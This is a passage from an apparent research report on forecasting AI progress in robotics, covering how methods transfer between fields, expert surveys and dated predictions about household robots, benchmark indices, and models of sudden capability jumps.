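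Other choices make transfers look more surprising than they were. Earlier proposals of a transfer are easy to miss, especially those made in informal writing, and finding one would change that case from unexpected to anticipated.

### Independent measures

Counts of conference papers don't depend on a handpicked list of successes. Reuss searched submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, for the keyword "Vision-Language-Action". The totals for all subjects come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*:

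| Conference | Keyword matches | All submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 9 | 11,672 | 0.08% |
| ICLR 2026 | 164 | 19,809 | 0.83% |

Only one submission matched in 2024. The number of matches grew 18-fold from 2025 to 2026, while their share of all submissions grew about 11-fold because the conference also grew. The keyword became common only after RT-2, so part of the rise comes from people adopting a name for work they might have done anyway. Reuss projected more than 2,100 such submissions for 2027, about 13 times as many as in 2026, but suspected that growth might level off.

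Robotics papers show a similar rise. Label Studio's *What 1,228 Vision-Language-Action Papers Say About the Robot Data Problem* reports that the number of vision-language-action papers grew fivefold in a year, while robotics research as a whole grew 127%. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), 76% of 327 papers on foundation models and language models in robotics dated from 2023 or 2024, though the sample drew partly on newsletters and social media, which favor recent work. These counts show how fast a transfer spreads after it succeeds, but they are little help in predicting one, since the rise at ICLR came two years after RT-2.

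Citations might show which fields borrow from each other. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,559 papers on language, vision and general machine learning from 2015 to 2024, and compared citations within and between fields with the number expected if authors ignored field boundaries. From 2022 to 2024, papers in each field cited their own field at about twice the expected rate. Vision papers cited machine learning papers at 1.12 times the expected rate, but cited language papers at only 0.11 times. Most ideas apparently circulate within a field, and general machine learning may link the fields. That fits the history of diffusion and transformers, but the study did not include robotics. Neither did *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which found fairly stable directions of borrowing among five other subfields.

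Muntakim and colleagues also classified the links between papers, and only 7.6% connected a paper to a future direction that another paper had proposed. The figure is rough, because their software found such proposals by searching for typical phrases and then extended the links to papers with similar content. Still, it suggests that lists of future work cover a small part of the research that follows, even within a field.

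Medicine has a longer record of unplanned uses. *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving* estimates that about 42% of the new functions found for existing drugs came from properties that nobody had been looking for. Most of the radical innovations in its sample arose this way, and nearly all of those were in markets far from the drug's original one. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes Sampat's study of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Among drugs that Sampat could trace to a grant for a particular disease, 23% were first approved for a different disease. Among publications, 50% to 60% were outside the grant's main disease area.

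These figures are close to the tally's range of a fifth to a half, but they measure something different. Sampat acknowledges that it isn't necessarily a surprise when research crosses from one disease to another, because some of the institutes fund basic research in the hope that it will. Many researchers in generative modeling likewise want general methods. The medical studies mainly show that a large share of the uses of research is normally unplanned, so a large share in AI needs no special explanation.

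### From control to text generation

Methods have also moved the other way. The most important is learning from human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues developed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A network learned to give each clip a total reward R that would explain these choices:

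P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. The robot then trained on the learned reward with reinforcement learning. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

A reward for a good summary or a polite answer is just as hard to write down. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, using passages of text instead of the clips. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model whose summaries people preferred to ones written by humans. Under the tally's rules, that is a lag of 3.2 years. The method then helped turn GPT-3 into the assistants that led to ChatGPT, and WebGPT's reward model came from the same line of work.

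The reinforcement learning algorithm in those experiments, proximal policy optimization, had also come from control. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The equations of state-space models come from control engineering, where Kalman used them around 1960 to estimate the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. Language researchers adapted these models to long texts in the 2020s, and agents began using the new version in 2023.

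Because influence runs both ways between generative modeling and control, an advance is often closer to control from the start than its first application suggests. Ho moved from imitation learning to diffusion, and the 2020 diffusion paper came from Berkeley, where Janner and Levine later worked on Diffuser. These connections may partly explain why diffusion reached control fairly quickly. Byte-pair encoding, which took more than eight years to transfer, came from machine translation, a field with few such ties to robotics.

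## What experts and forecasters expected

Research papers often describe planned work but seldom include dates for when it will succeed. Surveys of AI researchers do include dates, and several of the early dates for robots have passed. In 2016, researchers overestimated how quickly robots would improve over the next few years and underestimated programs that write text and code. In 2025, a roboticist set 15 tasks for robots that he expected to remain unsolved for more than a year, but one company completed most of them in about three months.

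### Three surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016 and covered 32 tasks, each of which at least 24 people answered questions about. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Some respondents named the year by which a task would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible by a fixed year. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer.

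The table shows when the combined forecast reached 50% for five of the tasks. The last column comes from Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 forecasts in February 2023.

| Task | Expected date | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, with non-specialized robot hardware | Late 2024 | No |
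| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice, after less than 10 minutes of play | Late 2028 | No |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Use a short video of a scene to make a realistic one from a very different angle | Early 2028 | Yes |

Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and judged that ten were. The totals were close, but the researchers erred in both directions on individual tasks. They had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance, and four of those, folding laundry and three video game tasks, were not done. Six tasks that they had considered less likely were done, and all six involve producing text, code or video.

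Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the task was done and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or if they had expected every task that much sooner. A uniform correction would not have helped much, because the robot dates needed to move later and the text and code dates earlier.

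AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked 738 researchers nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 in autumn 2023. Between the two surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11. On average, it moved one year earlier. Respondents in 2023 still expected robots to fold laundry within ten years, and thought it would take 17 years before one could wire a new house.

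The way a question is asked can change forecasts more than a year of news does. One 2023 survey question asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named a year put this 17 years away, while those who gave chances for fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 for tasks, but 2116 for a similar question about occupations. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not about tasks.

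Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists 2026 as the expected date for both the LEGO task and the unfamiliar-games task, which matches the answers given in 2016 by the people who named a year. It also describes the laundry task as folding laundry as well as the best humans, which is a harder test than matching the median shop employee.

### What robots could do by 2026

By the survey's standard, robots were still too slow at folding laundry in February 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. But they took about five times as long as a person with a towel, and about twenty times as long with an inside-out T-shirt. DYNA Robotics came closer to the required speed, folding napkins at about 60% of a person's pace. In 2016,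 the median respondent who named a year gave a 90% chance that robots would meet the standard by 2026, which now looks too optimistic.

Rivière and Denain looked at assembling IKEA furniture rather than LEGO, but both require following a plan with many different parts. The best demonstration they found was a robot that held one type of plank in place while a person did all the screwing.

The 2016 forecast for unfamiliar games may have been about right or two years too late, depending on which answers one uses. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human in the games of ARC-AGI-3. However, those games are turn-based, while the survey question covered any computer game, including difficult ones.

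Rivière and Denain also sort tasks by how close they are to everyday use:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse |
| Works in the lab | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with serious limits | Cleaning a kitchen, inserting a key |
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, partly because companies can design the warehouse around them. Most of the other demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place. Laundry is partly an exception. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and one of Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots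 still fail at about 88% of household tasks. A forecast about household robots can therefore look right or wrong depending on whether it concerns a demonstration video, the average success rate over many tasks, or a commercial product.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged companies to build robots that could do 15 household tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. Companies had to show the robot working autonomously in an uncut video at normal speed. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

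Holson chose tasks that seemed to require abilities existing robots lacked. Most of these robots learned by behavior cloning, from hundreds of demonstrations per task. They had no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and, Holson guessed, a precision of 1 to 3 cm. That is precise enough to fold a towel, but he thought that using a key or spreading peanut butter would require new techniques.

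Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson expected some bronze tasks to be completed within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. In the original challenge, he had estimated that one gold task, hanging up a dress shirt, was 3 to 10 years away.

On December 22, Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which shows robots washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich and opening a lock with a key. The company had trained its existing model, π0.6, a little further for each task, mostly on less than nine hours of new recordings. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. This count seems to include peeling an orange with a tool, which the company does not count because the rules forbid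 tools. The robot also picked the key up from a table, although Holson had wanted someone to drop it into the robot's hand.

Holson had been right that the robots lacked force sensors, but wrong that they needed them for these tasks. Cameras on the wrists showed how the rubber fingers and the objects bent, and the network could judge the force from that. With enough demonstrations, this worked even for the key.

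Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the tasks, without the earlier robot training that π0.6 had received. It completed none of them and on average got only 9% of the way through, so knowledge from the internet was clearly not enough. The company did not report the reverse test, a model with the robot training but no internet pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much the internet data helped.

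Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now thought at least six. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a follow-up with harder tasks such as catching a thrown egg and putting a cover on a duvet, he wrote that robots had completed tasks from the first set about a year and three months sooner than he expected. He was also less confident in his guesses than before. No one had yet completed the dress shirt task, which Physical Intelligence hadn't attempted because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

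Holson still expects a long delay between a good video and a product. Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He estimates that each step toward handling more situations takes about ten times as much data. Rivière and Denain found a sign of the same problem in the demonstration where a robot used a key. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

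This may explain why Holson's estimate for home robots fell by less than the Olympics result might suggest. The result removed most of his doubt that a robot could do useful things in a home at all, but it gave him little evidence about how long it would take to make one dependable.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who cofounded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored it every year since. Many of them give a year before which something will not happen. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reviewed the remaining ones in mid-2026:

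| Predicted event | Not before | Brooks's assessment in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Not yet due |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a lab, 2030 as an expensive product | No lab demonstration yet |
| A robot can help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
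| A robot can carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a lab, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |

All four predictions still hold on this assessment, and Brooks now thinks some were too optimistic. He judges the results himself, and predicting that something won't happen before a given year is fairly safe if that year is close. Still, the predictions were informative in 2018. The researchers surveyed two years earlier had expected robots to fold laundry as fast as shop employees by early 2022, and Brooks was much more accurate about robots in homes.

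*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" in the decade to 2036. A video of a robot that succeeds in using a key half the time wouldn't contradict this, because the prediction is only about deployable dexterity.

Touch is central to the argument about dexterity. Holson points out that human hands are full of sensors, that nothing comparable exists for robots, and that a person steering a robot remotely can't feel what it touches. Physical Intelligence's success with cameras weakens this argument for some tasks. Newer evidence suggests that touch still matters and that general models can use it. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), a Chinese report on the robotics industry after Astra, describes tests in which a Tsinghua University team gave Astra a few demonstrations and showed it readings from touch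 sensors in the gripper as pictures. Astra's average success rate on the UniVTAC benchmark was 93.8%, compared with 76.3% with cameras alone. For pulling out a key, the rate rose from 30% to 90%.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that researchers would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed. He now counts language models as that thing and *Attention Is All You Need*, from 2017, as the paper, but admits that he "had no idea it would be LLMs". He had based his prediction on 42 years of watching how fast ideas spread through AI and robotics. This helped him predict the timing well, but not that the next important method for robots would come from text generation.

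### Why researchers doubted that language models could control robots

In surveys like those of Grace and colleagues, respondents estimate when a task will become feasible, but not how. Someone could correctly predict when robots will be able to do laundry without anticipating any of the transfers that make it possible. To find out what people thought of a particular method, one has to look for arguments about it.

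Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, summarizes the arguments against letting language models control robots directly. The essay is dated September 7, four days after Astra's release, but cites earlier work and commentary for each objection. According to Isola, the common view was that language models might help with high-level planning but were not ready for full control, for three reasons:

- They respond too slowly for a world that keeps moving.
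- They are bad at judging positions and shapes in space.
- They don't understand physical causes and effects well enough.

The objection about delay has held up best. 徐 reports that in a test by NVIDIA, Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose each motion. In another test, led by the company SenseTime, putting a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55.

The objection about space has weakened most, since Astra's lead on RoboDojo would be hard to explain without a fairly good sense of where things are. There is less evidence about causes and effects, but 徐's report includes a striking anecdote. Xu Huazhe, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua, split the lower end of a flower stem so that it was hard to put in a vase, and Astra pinched the halves together before pushing the stem in. Yet Astra's failures at inserting tubes and stacking blocks suggest that it still has trouble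 predicting or controlling what happens on contact.

Isola also argues that direct control by language models could change how fast robots improve. Companies usually put a lot of work into adapting a robot's software to one type of machine. A language model runs in a data center and can control many kinds of machine, so a robot with an internet connection could gain new abilities through a software update. If so, the 15 years between Waymo's early drives and Holson's first paid ride may be a poor guide to how long such abilities take to spread. But companies would still have to show that their robots are safe and reliable, which was much of the reason Waymo took so long.

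### Should Astra have been a surprise?

Two statements from the year before Astra show what well-informed people expected. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence wrote that language models "by themselves do not solve physical intelligence", because people rarely describe physical skills in text, such as how to move an arm to scrub a pan. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the alternative, but it had also just seen a vision-language model fail at every Olympic task. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain predicted that general models such as Gemini 3 Pro would play a growing role in deciding where objects belong or keeping track of a plan. Neither predicted that a general model would soon outperform specialized policies at choosing a robot's motions on a public benchmark.

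Anthropic came closest to anticipating a result like Astra's, since its researchers thought direct control was worth testing and published their results in July. They also found that newer models were better at recognizing when a robot policy's next action would fail. In hindsight, one could cite this trend, SayCan and Code as Policies to argue that Astra's result was only a matter of time. But in July, one could have cited the best model's 5.5% success rate to argue that direct control was still years away.

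Hindsight also affects opinions collected after September. One person in the industry told 徐 that robotics companies had been prepared for a shift from vision-language-action models to world models, but that very few had thought of a general language model. Others play down the result, including Zhu Xing, who runs the robotics company Ant Lingbo and calls Astra a tool for making research more efficient. In an informal poll of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a robotics conference held around the start of October, about a third thought that robotics research was over, though the largest group saw large models as a useful tool. Nobody had asked the same researchers in August, so the poll can't show how many changed their minds.

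A dated forecast would have been better evidence. In August, for example, a forecaster could have given a probability that a general language model, with no learned policy beneath it, would have the highest average score on RoboDojo by the end of the year, and anyone could have checked that forecast in September.

Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, gave forecasts both before and after Astra. In August he said that general-purpose robots were two to three years away. In October he said one to two years, and that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough. He also said that robots might be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7 might solve the problem of robot intelligence outright. Jia Peng, a cofounder of another Chinese robotics company, accepts that Astra can cope with unfamiliar spaces, but expects it to take three to five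 years before such models do productive work with robots.

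## Forecasting when transfers cause jumps

In August 2026, a forecaster could have predicted Astra's robot results by extending past trends, inferring robot skill from a model's general ability, or counting how often other technologies had improved suddenly. Each method has worked in some cases, but none gave much reason to expect a jump that autumn.

### Playground's robot index

Playground combines the results of several robot benchmarks into one rating per policy. It also sells evaluations, so it benefits when people are excited about robots. The ratings work like those in chess. The odds that policy A outscores policy B on the same benchmark are

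odds = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

where R is a policy's rating, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Playground compares the leading policy with π0, which led the index in October 2024. The leader's odds of beating π0 grew by a factor of 2.4 in the year to August 2026, then by a factor of more than nine in the next three months, to about 104 to one. Most of that three-month gain came within eight days in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points, which raised the odds fivefold.

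These figures imply that the odds rose almost fivefold in the ten months before August 2025, so progress had slowed before the jump.

Odds can exaggerate practical progress, but a simpler measure from Playground also shows the acceleration. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

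### Extending the trend

A forecaster who expected the odds to keep growing 2.4-fold a year would have predicted 1.24-fold growth in the next quarter. At that rate, a ninefold gain takes two and a half years. The trend over the whole period since October 2024 is faster, but even at that rate a ninefold gain would have taken about 20 months.

Trend extrapolation has a better record for software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR (2026) stands by its original estimate that this horizon had doubled every six to seven months over the long run. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

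In 2025 METR applied the same method to other domains, including simulated robotics. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends across domains, but horizons of very different lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

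If two domains improve at the same rate, the gap between them converts into a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

With a doubling time of seven months, a 40- to 100-fold gap puts computer use about three to four years behind software. With the recent doubling time of about 110 days, the lag is 19 to 24 months.

A rough check on computer use supports the method. Dividing Opus 4.5's software horizon by 40 to 100 gives about three to seven minutes, which should be enough for many tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, people take a median of about 112 seconds on these tasks and succeed about 73% of the time. The best AI score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%.

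But a transfer can break the assumption that both domains improve at the same rate. If a general model learns to control a robot through training for something else, robotics can catch up quickly while software continues on its old trend. The formula does not predict this because it treats the gap as fixed.

### Predicting from general ability

The second method uses the fact that models good at one task tend to be good at others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single factor, roughly a weighted average of the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained about 97%.

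They then described each model m by a short list of abilities S_m, estimated from its test scores:

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

logit(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

C is the computing power used in training, and θ and ν describe how efficiently model family f turns computing power into ability. E is the error rate on a new task, and logit(E) means log(E / (1 − E)). The second equation is the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit it to many small public models and then apply it to a model whose developer keeps the computing power secret.

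Ruan and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks for software agents. They fitted the equations to weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of the strongest ones, but the test set had only three results, two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2. On both benchmarks, programming ability was an important predictor of success as an agent.

Programming ability also predicts skill with robots. Across 21 language models in Playground's index, the rank correlation between robot ratings and scores on 13 coding benchmarks is 0.81. But a line fitted to the models released before October underestimates the two new leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the line, which triples its odds of winning a comparison, and GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above, which multiplies its odds by nine. The earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the line. Also accounting for general intelligence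 scores barely changes the result.

Comparing successive models shows how loose the connection can be:

| Change of model | Average coding percentile | Change in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | +317 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | +70 |

Playground suggests that some labs have begun training their models specifically for robots, but notes that its public results can't establish the cause. If so, part of November's jump came from targeted training, and predicting the jump would have required knowing the labs' plans. General ability predicts new skills best when labs keep training their models in much the same way.

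### How well did agent forecasts do?

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made dated predictions that we can now check. They used two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and c, d, e and f are fitted to past results. In tests on older models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Some of those tests involved predictions only about two months ahead.

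In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026. One set assumed simple software around the model, and another assumed the best software available. The table compares these forecasts with the median predictions from a survey of 421 people, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and with the best scores at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert.

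| Benchmark | Simple software | Best software | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best software were six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, although the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. The survey was about as accurate as the equations on two benchmarks and much more accurate on RE-Bench.

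The forecasts for simple software were less accurate. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports a top score of 76.8% when every model used the same basic agent, far above the predicted 54%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected such agents to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 97% by September 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too cautious. These models probably needed elaborate software less as they learned to plan and check their own work.

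Their dates for the best software were nearly right on one benchmark and too late on another. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a secondary leaderboard, shows 93.9% in April. Their 95% interval for reaching 90% on Cybench began in April 2026. *Cybench* lists a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out by February, though that score covers only 35 of the 40 challenges.

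Pimpale's team forecast performance on benchmarks where models already had respectable scores. Direct robot control in July 2026 was harder to forecast, because scores at or near zero leave little to fit a curve to.

### How often do technologies jump?

Forecasters can estimate a base rate for jumps without data on the ability in question. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden progress in 38 historical trends, from ship sizes to explosives. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a record has been rising by two units a year and the next record, five years later, is 200 units higher, 100 years of progress came in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

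Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century of progress, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound.

The study gives two base rates for jumps of this size. An average trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, and 1.4% of new data points were jumps. The two rates lead to very different forecasts for AI, because AI benchmarks get new records much more often than bridges or ships do. In a field that sets ten records a year, the second rate implies a 13% chance of a jump each year, more than a hundred times as high as the first.

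The AI Impacts study also sets its threshold too high to be useful for robots, since it counts only jumps of at least ten years. Playground's index gained about two and a half years of progress in three months, a jump of a little over two years. By the study's standard, even AlexNet, the 2012 network that transformed image recognition, was not a jump, and chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018.

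Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The tonnage of British warships had 11 jumps of more than ten years' progress if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we fit an accelerating curve. Someone who had expected robot progress to accelerate would have been less surprised by the autumn of 2026.

### A model with occasional jumps

A forecaster can allow for jumps without knowing what will cause them. Suppose that the odds in Playground's index grow 1.24 times in a normal quarter and nine times in a jump quarter, and that each quarter has a one in eight chance of being a jump, whatever happened before. Over four quarters, the possible outcomes are:

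| Jump quarters | Probability | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 33.5% | 17 times |
| 2 | 7.2% | 125 times |
| 3 or 4 | 0.7% | over 900 times |

The median outcome is growth of 2.4 times, the same as in a year without jumps. Yet there is a 41% chance of at least one jump, and the mean is

(⅞ × 1.24 + ⅛ × 9)⁴ = 2.21⁴ ≈ 24

About 70% of this mean comes from the 8% of years with two or more jumps. A forecast is more useful if it gives both the chance of a jump and the growth expected without one, because the median alone hides the risk of a jump and the mean alone makes an unlikely outcome look typical.

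The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Frequency of jump quarters | Chance of a jump within a year | Median growth | Mean growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 40 | 10% | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| One in 16 | 23% | 2.4 times | 9 times |
| One in 8 | 41% | 2.4 times | 24 times |
| One in 6 | 52% | 17 times | 41 times |
| One in 4 | 68% | 17 times | 102 times |

The median doesn't change until the chance of a jump passes about 16% per quarter, and then it rises sevenfold. So two forecasters who nearly agree about jumps could publish very different medians.

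The assumed rate of one jump in eight quarters roughly matches the index, which had one such jump in about two years. The index is of interest here because it jumped, so the true rate is probably lower. Even if the eight quarters were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0.3% to 53% a quarter. The earlier finding that a fifth to a half of transfers were unexpected doesn't help much in estimating the rate, since an unexpected transfer can still bring gradual progress.

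The model also assumes that growth returns to normal after a jump. Playground estimates that the leader's odds have doubled about every five weeks since September, a pace that would increase them more than a thousandfold in a year. The best language model now completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a RoboDojo test with real robots. Playground projects that it would complete about nine in ten at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. Three months of data can't show which projection is closer to the truth.

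Jumps may also cluster. Two companies released the models behind November's gain eight days apart, perhaps because both had been working on the same problem. If jumps do cluster, more years would have none, and the years with jumps would tend to have more of them.

### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Pimpale and colleagues summarize Schaeffer's finding as showing that a jump on one measure can be smooth progress on another.

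Suppose that a robot has to get ten steps right to complete a task, and succeeds at each with probability q. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability

q¹⁰

Raising q from 62% to 86% raises the completion rate from about 0.8% to 22%. This is close to the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, so an apparent 25-fold improvement could come from a much smaller improvement in each step. But the error rate per step would still have fallen from 38% to 14%, so the scoring would have exaggerated a gain that was real and large.

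Partial credit reduces this effect. On Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 percentage points when only complete successes counted and by 13.5 points when incomplete attempts also earned credit.

Sometimes researchers also see a jump because they have tested too few models. Ruan and colleagues note that testing only five models across a wide range of sizes can make a steep but smooth curve look like a sudden break. With dozens of models, performance on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth curves. Ruan's team could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where performance would start to rise sharply.

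The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that finer measures smooth out some jumps but not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks of the same size from different random starting points. On an addition task, many learned to handle longer numbers either well or badly, with few in between, so a jump from one model to the next can be partly luck.

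A new way of using a model can also cause a jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Anthropic's movable cursor had a similar effect on robot control.

For many forecasts, it doesn't matter much whether the underlying ability improved smoothly. A robot that gets nine of ten steps right may still drop a plate, so people who want to use it care about complete success. Even if success rises smoothly with ability, it can jump suddenly over time, because companies release new models a few times a year and one release can cover a steep part of the curve. The argument about scoring matters most for predicting jumps, because if smooth progress underlies a jump, someone who measures the underlying ability can anticipate it.

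### Warning signs

Partial progress was visible before Astra. Berman and colleagues found in July that Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 and 4.1 to reach the target object, touch it and grasp it, although full success remained rare. They correctly expected future models to do better, but could not have predicted from their data that a large gain was two months away.

These intermediate steps can also mislead. Claude Mythos Preview completed more tasks than Opus 4.6 but touched and grasped objects less often, because Opus made more mistakes and had to correct them. Some abilities improve without visible warning. On precision tasks, Playground measured no progress in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds rose 21-fold in the next three months.

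Researchers might find earlier signs inside the models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses precursors in the network to try to predict when an ability will appear during training. It reports that its results don't yet apply to frontier models. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and labs train each large model only once, so researchers lack comparison runs in which the ability failed to appear.

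Running the same control tests on every new general model is more practical today. These tests can't predict a jump before the model exists, but they can reveal one before many people use the model. Testers should give each model good tools as well as simple ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software. A robot test with a poor interface could also miss an ability.

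Outside evaluators can't do all of this testing. METR says one evaluation of software skills usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it says it doesn't have the capacity to evaluate every notable model. Developers have access to their models earlier and could run the tests before release.

Response time and cost are easier to track than hidden abilities. Berman and colleagues estimate that language models would have to respond roughly a hundred times faster to balance a legged robot in real time. If response times halved every year, models would reach that speed in about seven years. Response time is much less useful for predicting what fixed arms will do.

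Cost can fall suddenly, because it depends on the success rate:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

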